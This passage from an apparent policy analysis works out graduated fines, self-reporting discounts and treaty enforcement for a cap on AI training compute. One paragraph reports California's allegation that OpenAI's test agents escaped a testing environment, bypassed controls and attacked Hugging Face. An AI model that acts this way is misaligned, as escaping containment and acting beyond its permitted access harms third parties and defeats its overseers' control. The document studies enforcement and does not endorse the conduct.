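Once it has stopped, the developer can report the overrun or hope that nobody finds it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a risk-neutral offender will report if the fine for a reported offence is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. If the full fine is F and the chance of paying it is p, they would set the fine for a reported offence at pF, a discount of F(1 − p). Offenders then pay the same on average, so deterrence is unchanged, and the authorities save the cost of investigating those who confess. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, which makes the expected fine $100. If people who report pay $99, they will come forward, and the expected fine falls by only $1.

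For a compute cap, the fine for a reported overrun of size x, R(x), has to stay between two limits:

g(x) < R(x) ≤ p(x)F(x).

If R(x) is below the lower limit, a developer can break the cap, report itself and still profit. If R(x) is above the upper limit, the developer is better off not reporting. The lower limit is below the upper limit whenever the full fine passes the compliance test. The table applies both limits to the constant rate.

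| Size of the run | Assumed gain | Full fine | Expected fine if silent | Discount at which reporting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million | 50% |
| 2 times the cap | $200 million | $600 million | $300 million | 67% |
| 10 times the cap | $1,000 million | $5,400 million | $2,700 million | 81% |

A 50% discount works at every size, provided the drafter sets the rate slightly above $600 million so that the smallest breach loses money. A 75% discount would be too generous, because a developer that reported itself would make $15 million from the smallest breach and $50 million from the middle one. The drafter also should not give each size the discount in the last column, because the reported fine would then rise exactly as fast as the gain, and a developer that planned to report would have no reason to keep the overrun small.

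Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small when they have a lot. A developer that sees a 0.2 chance of paying the fine if it stays silent will report only if the discount is at least 80%, while one that expects inspectors to find the breach, and puts the chance of paying at 0.9, needs only 10%. But an 80% discount would cut the fine for the smallest breach to $12 million, well below the gain from the breach. When the chance of paying is only 0.2, the full fine has to exceed $150 million for a discount to attract reports without encouraging breaches.

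A developer could also admit to a small overrun to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several acts of different severity and find that the authorities should still check people who confess, and should check those who admit to less more often. Let r be the fine for the act someone reports, r_max the highest reported fine, and s the maximum penalty, which is the total that anyone caught lying must pay. The chance of a check should then be

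(r_max − r)/(s − r).

With a 50% discount, the fines for self-reported breaches in the example are $30 million, $300 million and $2,700 million, and the maximum penalty is $5,400 million. The regulator should check 50% of developers that report no overrun, 49.7% of those that report a 10% overrun, 47% of those that report reaching twice the cap, and none of those that report reaching ten times the cap. A developer that trained at ten times the cap but reported a 10% overrun would pay $30 million at once and have a 49.7% chance of paying another $5,370 million. Its expected total is $2,700 million, the same as if it had reported truthfully. Self-reporting therefore saves few inspections when breaches of a cap vary this much in size.

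In the model, if the discount works, everyone who broke the rule confesses, so the only people the authorities punish for false reports are innocent. With measurement errors of up to 30%, a regulator that imposed the maximum penalty whenever its own estimate was higher than the developer's would often punish honest developers. It should reserve that penalty for falsified records and undeclared runs.

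### Repairing the breach

Reporting can also reduce the harm. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that polluters who report always clean up as far as is worthwhile, while those who stay silent clean up only if caught. The government can also threaten silent polluters with heavier fines at no cost, and so deter pollution equally well with less enforcement. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, describes a later model by Innes in which offenders who can report spend less on avoiding detection.

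The saving on concealment could be large. Under the constant rate, a developer at ten times the cap with a 0.9 chance of paying expects a fine of $4,860 million. If it can spend $100 million to reduce that chance to 0.5, its expected cost of staying silent falls to $2,800 million, including the money spent on concealment. The regulator would then have to discount the fine by at least 48% to attract a report, whereas 10% would be enough if the developer couldn't conceal the breach.

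A developer can do the equivalent of a clean-up by stopping training, keeping the model secure and deleting the version that exceeds the cap. This works best before release, since nobody can recall copies the public has already downloaded. A developer that deletes a 10% overrun has wasted $10 million of compute and gained no better model to sell, so it might seem safe to forgive the whole fine.

An amnesty can encourage breaches because the developer may wait to see how the model turns out before deciding whether to report. Suppose a breach at twice the cap is equally likely to gain $500 million or to lose the $100 million spent on extra compute. The average gain is $200 million, as before, and the expected fine of $300 million makes the breach unprofitable on average. Now suppose the law waives the fine for any developer that reports the breach and deletes the model. If the model is good,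 the developer stays silent and expects to keep $200 million after the fine. If the model is disappointing, the developer reports the breach, deletes the model and loses only $100 million. The developer now makes $50 million on average, so the breach is worthwhile.

A fine of more than $100 million for developers that delete the model would remove this profit. As long as the fine was below $300 million, a developer with a disappointing model would still report it. The law could also set a short reporting deadline, starting when the run crosses the cap, so the developer has to decide before it knows what the model can do. Deletion should also cover the model's outputs, or the developer could use them to train a smaller model first.

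### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since the 1990s, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced civil penalties for companies that report their own violations. The reduction applies only to the part of the penalty that reflects the gravity of the violation. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, reports it and meets the policy's other conditions pays none of that part. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in it. In both cases, the EPA can still collect the economic benefit the company gained from the violation.

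The table applies the policy to the constant rate, with the assumed gain as the economic benefit and the rest of the fine as the gravity part.

| Size of the run | Expected fine if silent | Reported fine with no gravity part | Reported fine with 75% off the gravity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $30 million | $30 million | $37.5 million |
| 2 times the cap | $300 million | $200 million | $300 million |
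| 10 times the cap | $2,700 million | $1,000 million | $2,100 million |

If the regulator waives the gravity part of the penalty, a developer that reports a breach pays exactly what it gained. It makes no profit, but it has no reason to prefer a small overrun to a large one. If the regulator couldn't prove the whole gain, the developer would keep some profit. A minimum charge per FLOP that applies even to reported breaches would address both problems.

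Some of the EPA's conditions would suit a compute cap. The company must report before a regulator would probably have found the violation. The time limit for reporting starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't delay it by choosing not to look at the logs.

Other conditions of the EPA policy would need to change. Companies have 21 days to report a violation and usually 60 days to correct it. The developer in the example uses 1% of the cap each day, so it could use another 21% of the cap before its report was due and 60% before it had to stop. The EPA also gives no discount for violations that companies find through monitoring the law already requires. If a compute law required running totals during training, developers would find almost every accidental overrun that way and get no discount.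 The policy excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, so if a legislature declared every overrun an imminent risk, none would qualify for a similar discount.

### Whether companies use the discount

Stafford models a company that decides whether to comply, whether to audit itself and whether to disclose what it finds. A penalty discount alone can't make more companies comply, because it only makes violations cheaper. Any benefit has to come from faster repairs, or from inspectors using the time they save to pursue deliberate violators. She examined about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities between 1992 and 2001 and found no significant evidence that the Audit Policy had changed overall compliance. Her data include only the violations that inspectors detected, so she couldn't tell how many others companies corrected on their own.

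Most of what companies disclose is minor. Stafford cites a study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico in which the typical disclosure was something like failing to file a report. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that used the policy with a random sample of 551 that had been caught breaking environmental law and had not used it. Large companies used it more than small ones, and companies used it more for violations of reporting rules than for serious emissions or permit violations. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use, which is a problem for the theory that companies report because they fear inspectors will catch them.

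*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, is more encouraging. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators moved enforcement resources away from them. But companies that volunteer may already be better managed, so the policy may have done more to identify good companies than to improve them.

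Rewarding self-reporting with lighter inspection would be risky under a compute cap. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* finds that more lenient future enforcement leads companies to disclose more accidental violations, but that under reasonable conditions they may substitute self-policing for deliberate compliance. A developer could report a harmless 10% overrun, earn the regulator's trust and then hide a run at ten times the cap. The evidence from environmental enforcement supports a discount for reporting small accidents, but gives little reason to expect that a developer would confess to a large breach it had planned.

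### Counting days and violations

A penalty clause must also specify the unit on which fines are charged. The AI Kill Switch Act charges fines by the day, so a developer can reduce them by using more chips to finish sooner. The developer that noticed its overrun at 1.1 times the cap would need another 90 days to reach twice the cap. It would gain about $1.9 million a day, so if it had a one-half chance of paying, the daily fine would have to exceed $3.8 million to deter it. With ten times as many chips, it would need only nine days and gain about $19 million a day, so the daily fine would have to exceed $38 million.

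If the regulator multiplied the daily fine by the speed of the cluster, the fine would become a charge per FLOP. Daily fines make more sense for duties that concern time, such as reporting promptly or obeying an order to stop.

When fines are set per violation, the total can depend heavily on what counts as one violation, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that in July 2026 OpenAI's experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs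 and has obstructed the state's investigation.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California filed the suit on 16 November and alleges that about 700 agents took part. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI had reported in August that its models bypassed controls and compromised parts of its own systems and Hugging Face's. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards and that the July incident had not affected customer data.

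The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court found both liable and treated the Hugging Face attack as one violation, the penalty would be $5,000. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, $3.5 million if it counted 700 agents, and $5 billion if it counted a million people who had read a misleading statement. These are illustrations, and the court may count differently.

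Counting each defendant separately also makes the penalty depend on how a company is organised. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names five OpenAI corporate entities and the company's chief executive.

If a legislature used California's amount to enforce a compute cap and treated each training run as one violation, two defendants would owe $5,000 however large the overrun. To match the constant rate with fines of $2,500, the law would have to treat every 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP over the cap as a separate violation, which is about two weeks' work for one A100 chip. Writing the rate into the law would be simpler. Counting incidents can also discourage reporting, because each incident a company discloses may become another violation.

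Surrendering profits would matter far more to a developer that exceeded a cap, but with a 50% chance of having to pay, it would remove only half of the expected gain. The profit from the conduct alleged in California is also hard to identify. It might be the money OpenAI saved on safeguards, or the value of getting a model to market sooner.

### Raising the penalty for a second breach

Several of the laws and bills described earlier increase the penalty for repeat violations. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is useful only if the ordinary penalty deters too little, and they give two main reasons for doing it in that case. A record of offences may show that someone is more likely than others to offend again, an argument they trace partly to 1991 work by Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld. People also have an extra reason to avoid a first offence if they know that a conviction will raise the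 penalty for later ones.

A regulator can use a developer's record to judge whether an overrun was bad luck. Suppose four-fifths of developers are careful and have a 5% chance of accidentally exceeding the cap on any run, while the rest are careless and have a 40% chance. The chance that a developer is careless rises from 20% to 67% after one overrun, and to 94% after two in a row. A heavier fine for the second overrun therefore falls mostly on careless developers. But if a developer makes only one or two very large runs a year, the regulator may wait years to see a second overrun.

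A heavier fine for repeat breaches adds little deterrence when a developer needs only one breach. Suppose the highest fine is $600 million for a first breach and $2,100 million for any later one. Developer A expects to make $700 million from a first breach at ten times the cap. If it also wants to commit a second, being fined for the first would make the second unprofitable. The one-half chance of being fined and losing the second $700 million adds $350 million to the cost of the first breach, which still leaves a profit of $350 million. If a single run would put the developer far enough ahead of its rivals, it would not need a second breach, so the heavier fine would not deter it.

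In Winston Harrington's 1988 model of enforcement with restricted fines, regulators use companies' records to sort them into two groups, one inspected lightly and the other closely. A company caught breaking the rules moves into the closely inspected group, and can return to the lightly inspected one after inspectors find it complying. The prospect of returning can persuade a company to comply even when the fine alone would not.

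Suppose Developer A trains one model a year, the maximum fine is $600 million, and the chance of paying it is 0.2 under light inspection and 0.9 under close inspection. Training at ten times the cap earns the developer an expected $880 million under light inspection and $460 million under close inspection. If one year of compliance restores light inspection, the developer earns most by complying for that year and then breaking the cap again. This averages about $733 million a year, compared with $460 million from breaking the cap every year under close inspection.

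So the threat of close inspection prevents more breaches than the fine could, but the developer still breaks the cap in about five years out of six. That may be a reasonable result for a factory whose emissions are slightly too high, since each year of compliance reduces the total. Under a compute cap, it would leave five models far above the limit. A developer that wanted only one such model would also have no reason to return to light inspection by complying, because it wouldn't be planning another breach.

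Rewards for good conduct can influence such a developer if it values them in its lawful business. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) studies regulators that reward a strong compliance record as well as punishing violations, and companies that can leave the regulated activity. It finds that the highest possible penalty may not be best in these conditions. Suppose a clean record brings faster approval of lawful training runs, worth $20 million a year, and a developer caught in a breach loses this benefit for ten years. If the chance of being caught is one-half, the expected loss is $100 million, which is more than three times the gain from a 10% overrun but only a tenth of the gain from the largest breach.

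If a developer can pay only a limited amount, a heavier second fine may also leave less money for the first. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Winand Emons that raises the possibility of a lower penalty for the second offence. For a compute cap, the drafter should at least not lower the first fine to allow a larger second one. Multiplying the rate per FLOP for later breaches avoids this. If the rate were $600 million per 10^26 FLOP over the cap for a first breach and $900 million for later ones, a second breach of 10% would cost $90 million, while a first breach at ten times the cap would still cost $5.4 billion, if the developer could pay it.

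Repeat penalties can also undermine the discount for reporting. The EPA denies its discount to companies that have committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within the past three years. Under a similar rule, a developer that had reported one accidental overrun would face the full fine for the next, and might not report it. It might also hesitate to report the first if doing so gave it a record. The drafter could avoid counting small overruns as prior breaches if the developer reported them promptly and deleted the extra training, but start counting them if they kept happening.

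## Applying graduated penalties between states

A developer that faces a heavy fine in one country can train its model in another, so governments would have to agree on a cap by treaty to make it hold everywhere. Penalties would then apply to both states and developers. Each state would owe it to the others to keep training on its territory within the cap, and would enforce the cap against developers through its own law.

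International law doesn't normally treat a private company's acts as the state's own. If a state promised to prevent every run above the cap, a developer's secret overrun would put the state in breach, however good its inspectors were. If it promised only reasonable efforts, it would be in breach only if it had been careless. Penalties for states therefore have to depend on the state's part in the overrun as well as the overrun's size. A government that orders a 10% overrun may threaten the treaty more than one that fails to notice a twofold overrun but stops it on finding out.

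### How large runs move to the mildest country

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "regulatory flight" for the movement of activity to less regulated places. OpenAI has warned of this in arguing against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that warning and criticises the belief that governments must give up safety oversight because it slows developers too much. The criticism is more persuasive for safety assessments than for a cap, because an assessment only adds a cost to a run, while a cap takes away the whole gain from a larger one.

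Suppose Developer A's home country charges the constant rate of $600 million per 10^26 FLOP over the cap, and another country charges a flat fine of $100 million. The chance of paying is one-half in both, and moving the run abroad costs M, here $200 million. The developer will choose the cheaper country for each size of breach, so its expected cost is

E(x) = min[p₁F₁(x), p₂F₂(x) + M],

where 1 is the home country and 2 is the other.

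| Size of the run | Assumed gain | Expected fine at home | Expected fine abroad plus moving cost | Developer's best net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | $30 million | $30 million | $250 million | $0 |
| 2 times the cap | $200 million | $300 million | $250 million | −$50 million |
| 10 times the cap | $1,000 million | $2,700 million | $250 million | +$750 million |

The home country's schedule would deter the large run if the developer could not train elsewhere. With the second country available, the expected cost stops rising once a run reaches about 1.83 times the cap, and the developer trains abroad at ten times the cap. Moving costs the same for a run of any size, so only a large run justifies it. Raising the fine at home would not deter that run.

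Belfield proposes barring states without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips. This would deny the chips to countries outside the agreement, but a member with mild penalties would still have them.

### What a common minimum schedule would have to fix

A treaty could set a minimum rate per FLOP and let each state charge more. Members would also have to count FLOP the same way. If one country counted reinforcement learning and another counted only pretraining, a developer would train in the second.

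The minimum rate also has to apply to the largest breaches. If the second country adopted the constant rate but kept the $600 million penalty ceiling used earlier, the developer would still expect to make $500 million, after moving costs, from a breach at ten times the compute cap.

Equal fines are not enough if one country rarely enforces them. If the second country set its fine at the full constant rate, $5.4 billion, but there were only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it, the same run would still bring in $260 million after the expected fine and the cost of moving. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion to prevent the run. The treaty therefore also has to set minimum standards for inspection.

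Governments may be reluctant to punish developers they regard as national assets. *Local detours on a narrow path* discusses a treaty plan in which independent national regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. It argues that China's political system does not aim for that kind of independence. Any government could also fine a developer and return the money through a subsidy or a contract, so the treaty would have to forbid such refunds.

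Members could rely less on one another by letting a developer's home country collect any shortfall in the fine. If the country hosting the chips fined the developer $100 million for the largest breach, the home country would charge another $5.3 billion. The global minimum tax on large companies uses a similar top-up when a subsidiary is taxed at less than 15%. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main top-up rules. The United States is home to many leading AI developers, so it could demand a similar exemption from a compute treaty.

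### Compute limits and penalties in draft treaties

Drafters have worked out compute limits in much more detail than penalties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The 10^24 FLOP limit is a hundredth of the cap in the running example and lower than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

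*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and would require states to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. But it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. States that agree on a numerical threshold could therefore still disagree about the size of an overrun.

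The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP for training, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. Other drafts set training limits in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one that would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Response to a breach | Link to the size of the overrun |
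|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, then sabotage or military action | No scale; forceful action must be "necessary and proportionate" |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | "Appropriate measures" by each state | None |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | National law, with strict liability for harm and some criminal penalties | None; liability depends on the harm |

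The MIRI draft comes closest to a graduated penalty in its article on research. Each state must punish forbidden research with penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter it. The article on training contains no such rule. States must ban training runs above the limit and report and halt any they discover, but each state sets its own penalties for developers. Extending the research rule to training would be a small change to the text, though the parties would still need to define severity.

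Another clause treats small and large breaches alike by requiring the other parties to assume that any developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. The assumption would apply to a run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP as well as to one at 10^25. A state could not defend the smaller run by claiming that its purpose was harmless, though it could still argue that an airstrike was a disproportionate response.

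The draft gives a violator a reason to stop, because forceful measures must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased. How much training a state could finish before facing those measures depends on how quickly the coalition responds. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000, about the smallest they think intelligence services could probably find, would reach it in 28 hours and could perform more than four times that much computation in five days. A penalty that rose with each further FLOP would matter most in that period, before the other states had decided how to respond.

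Enforcement is weakest against the two leading states. They are the initial members of the council that rules on violations, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If finding a breach counts as a proactive decision, either state could block a finding against itself. Other states could still impose their own sanctions.

Several other proposals also leave open how severe the response should be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences, restricting trade, or having chips disable themselves at a FLOP limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the response to a serious violation as an unsolved problem, with options that range from breaking the agreement in return to cyberattacks and military strikes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states cannot switch off each other's chips, which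 leaves reputation as a great power's main reason to comply. Reputation may be a poor substitute for a graduated penalty, since a state might lose about as much trust for a twofold overrun as for a tenfold one.

### What international law already provides

If a treaty contains no penalties, the general rules on countermeasures apply. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a trade commitment, that a state takes to make another state stop a breach. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 51, countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake.

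The international law on countermeasures already calls for a milder response to a smaller breach, but the comparison between the two doesn't have to be exact. In 1978, a tribunal arbitrated a dispute in which France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States had threatened to stop some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal compared the two measures only roughly, and gave weight to the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses.

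A response that matches the injury may be too weak to deter, because some breaches go undetected. A domestic regulator can raise the fine to allow for this. States relying on Article 51 have no clear right to strengthen their response in the same way, because countermeasures are meant to restore compliance, not to punish. Countermeasures should be reversible where possible, and must stop once the violator has ended the breach and repaired the damage.

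A finished training run raises a difficulty because the forbidden act is over but the state still has the model. Miotti's draft partly solves this by banning the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. A state that kept the model would remain in breach, and other states could continue countermeasures until it deleted the model.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a more drastic response. If a state commits a "material breach" of a treaty among several states, a specially affected party can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. If one state's material breach radically changes everyone's position, as it might in an arms control treaty, any other party can suspend its own obligations.

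A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. This definition depends on which provision the state violated, regardless of the size of the violation. The cap would be the essential provision of a compute treaty, so a state could argue that even a 10% overrun by another state released it from the cap. The penalty would then jump sharply just above the cap, where honest measurements are least reliable, and it would take the form of more training by all the other states.

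Drafters can avoid this because a treaty may set its own rules on breach. They could define an overrun as a material breach only above, say, twice the cap, and list milder responses for anything smaller. They have less freedom over military action, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence to justify strikes before a superintelligence exists, which stretches the usual requirement of an actual or imminent armed attack.

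### Kyoto's charge of 1.3 tonnes

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, initially for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had its allowance for the next period cut by 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and lost the right to sell allowances.

The penalty rate was constant, but the penalty reduced the emissions a country was allowed in the next period. Over five years, an extra 30% is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year, so a country that expected the cost of cutting emissions to fall faster than that would save money by delaying. Countries also had to agree to their own limits for the next period, and one that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser limit or refuse any limit.

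Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before the penalty for missing its target could apply. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it gave notice in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounts for the period were drawn up. The consequences of leaving did not depend on how far Canada had exceeded its target, so the right to withdraw limited the penalty it could face.

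All 36 countries that took part to the end of the first period complied, nine of them only by buying credits from abroad, so the compliance committee never had to apply the 1.3 rate to an excess. This compliance is little evidence of how well the rate deters breaches, because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had left many countries far below their limits.

A compute treaty could similarly require a state to switch off chips in proportion to its overrun, but a multiple of 1.3 would be too low. In the running example, the smallest breach earns three times the cost of its extra compute and has a one-half chance of being punished, so the penalty would have to exceed six times the overrun to deter it. At the chip speed and utilisation used earlier, the state would switch off about 4,800 chips for a year after a 10% overrun, 48,000 after a twofold breach and 430,000 after a tenfold one. A government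 seeking a military advantage might accept even this penalty. However, the shutdown would be reversible, and other states could check it more easily than they could collect a fine.

The state would also have to remain bound until it had paid. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and a longer period could let an outsider overtake the members. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. A shorter notice period makes it easier for a state to leave before an investigation ends. The treaty could make the debt for an overrun fall due when the overrun occurs, so that withdrawal would not cancel it.

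### Iran's staged breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran's nuclear deal with six world powers set numerical limits that Iran later exceeded by increasing amounts. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3% to 5%, and weapons about 90%. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile at 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form, in return for relief from most nuclear sanctions.

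President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and by November his administration had restored all the American sanctions that the deal had lifted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them in the summer of 2019.

| Date | Iran's nuclear activity | Pressure on Iran |
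|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the stockpile limit and enriches to about 4.5% | US oil and banking sanctions already in force |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | Assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020 |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | Sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant days earlier |
| June 2025 | Holds about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Israeli and then American airstrikes |
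| September 2025 | Inspectors unable to verify the 60% stockpile | UN sanctions restored |

On one reading, Iran kept going because the sanctions were already close to their maximum. The United States had cut off most of Iran's legal oil trade before Iran broke any limit, so raising enrichment from 4.5% to 20% and then to 60% brought little further punishment. The sanctions would then have failed the incremental test. They had also punished Iran while it was complying, which removes a reason to obey. Stigler made the same point about convicting the innocent.

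Alternatively, Iran may have broken the limits to gain bargaining power. It announced its first steps in advance, at intervals of 60 days, and said it would reverse them if it received the promised economic benefits. A state that expects to trade its breach for concessions has more to gain from a larger breach, so a moderately higher penalty for each step might not have stopped Iran. The timing also suggests retaliation. Iran's parliament ordered the move to 20% after the assassination, and the move to 60% followed the sabotage within a week.

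Iran's behaviour in 2023 suggests that other states could still influence the size of the breach. During talks with Washington on prisoners and frozen funds, Iran cut its production of 60% uranium from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3, then returned to the earlier rate late in the year. Stricter enforcement of sanctions could also have added to the pressure, because Iran's oil exports had recovered strongly by then, mostly through sales to China. Iran also stopped short of 90% enrichment, perhaps because it expected a military attack if it went further. The heavy sanctions already in place probably reduced the added penalty for each further step, but they don't explain the whole sequence.

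The European parties did have one large sanction in reserve. Any remaining party could restore the earlier UN sanctions by reporting significant non-performance, and the Security Council could stop this only by passing a resolution, which a permanent member could veto. But the mechanism restored all the sanctions at once, whether Iran had enriched to 4.5% or 60%, and it was due to expire in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany held off using it for six years, then began the 30-day process on 28 August 2025.

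By then Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in response to the airstrikes. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium enriched to 60% and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran agreed with the IAEA on how to resume inspections, but the three governments judged this insufficient and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran then declared the inspection agreement void.
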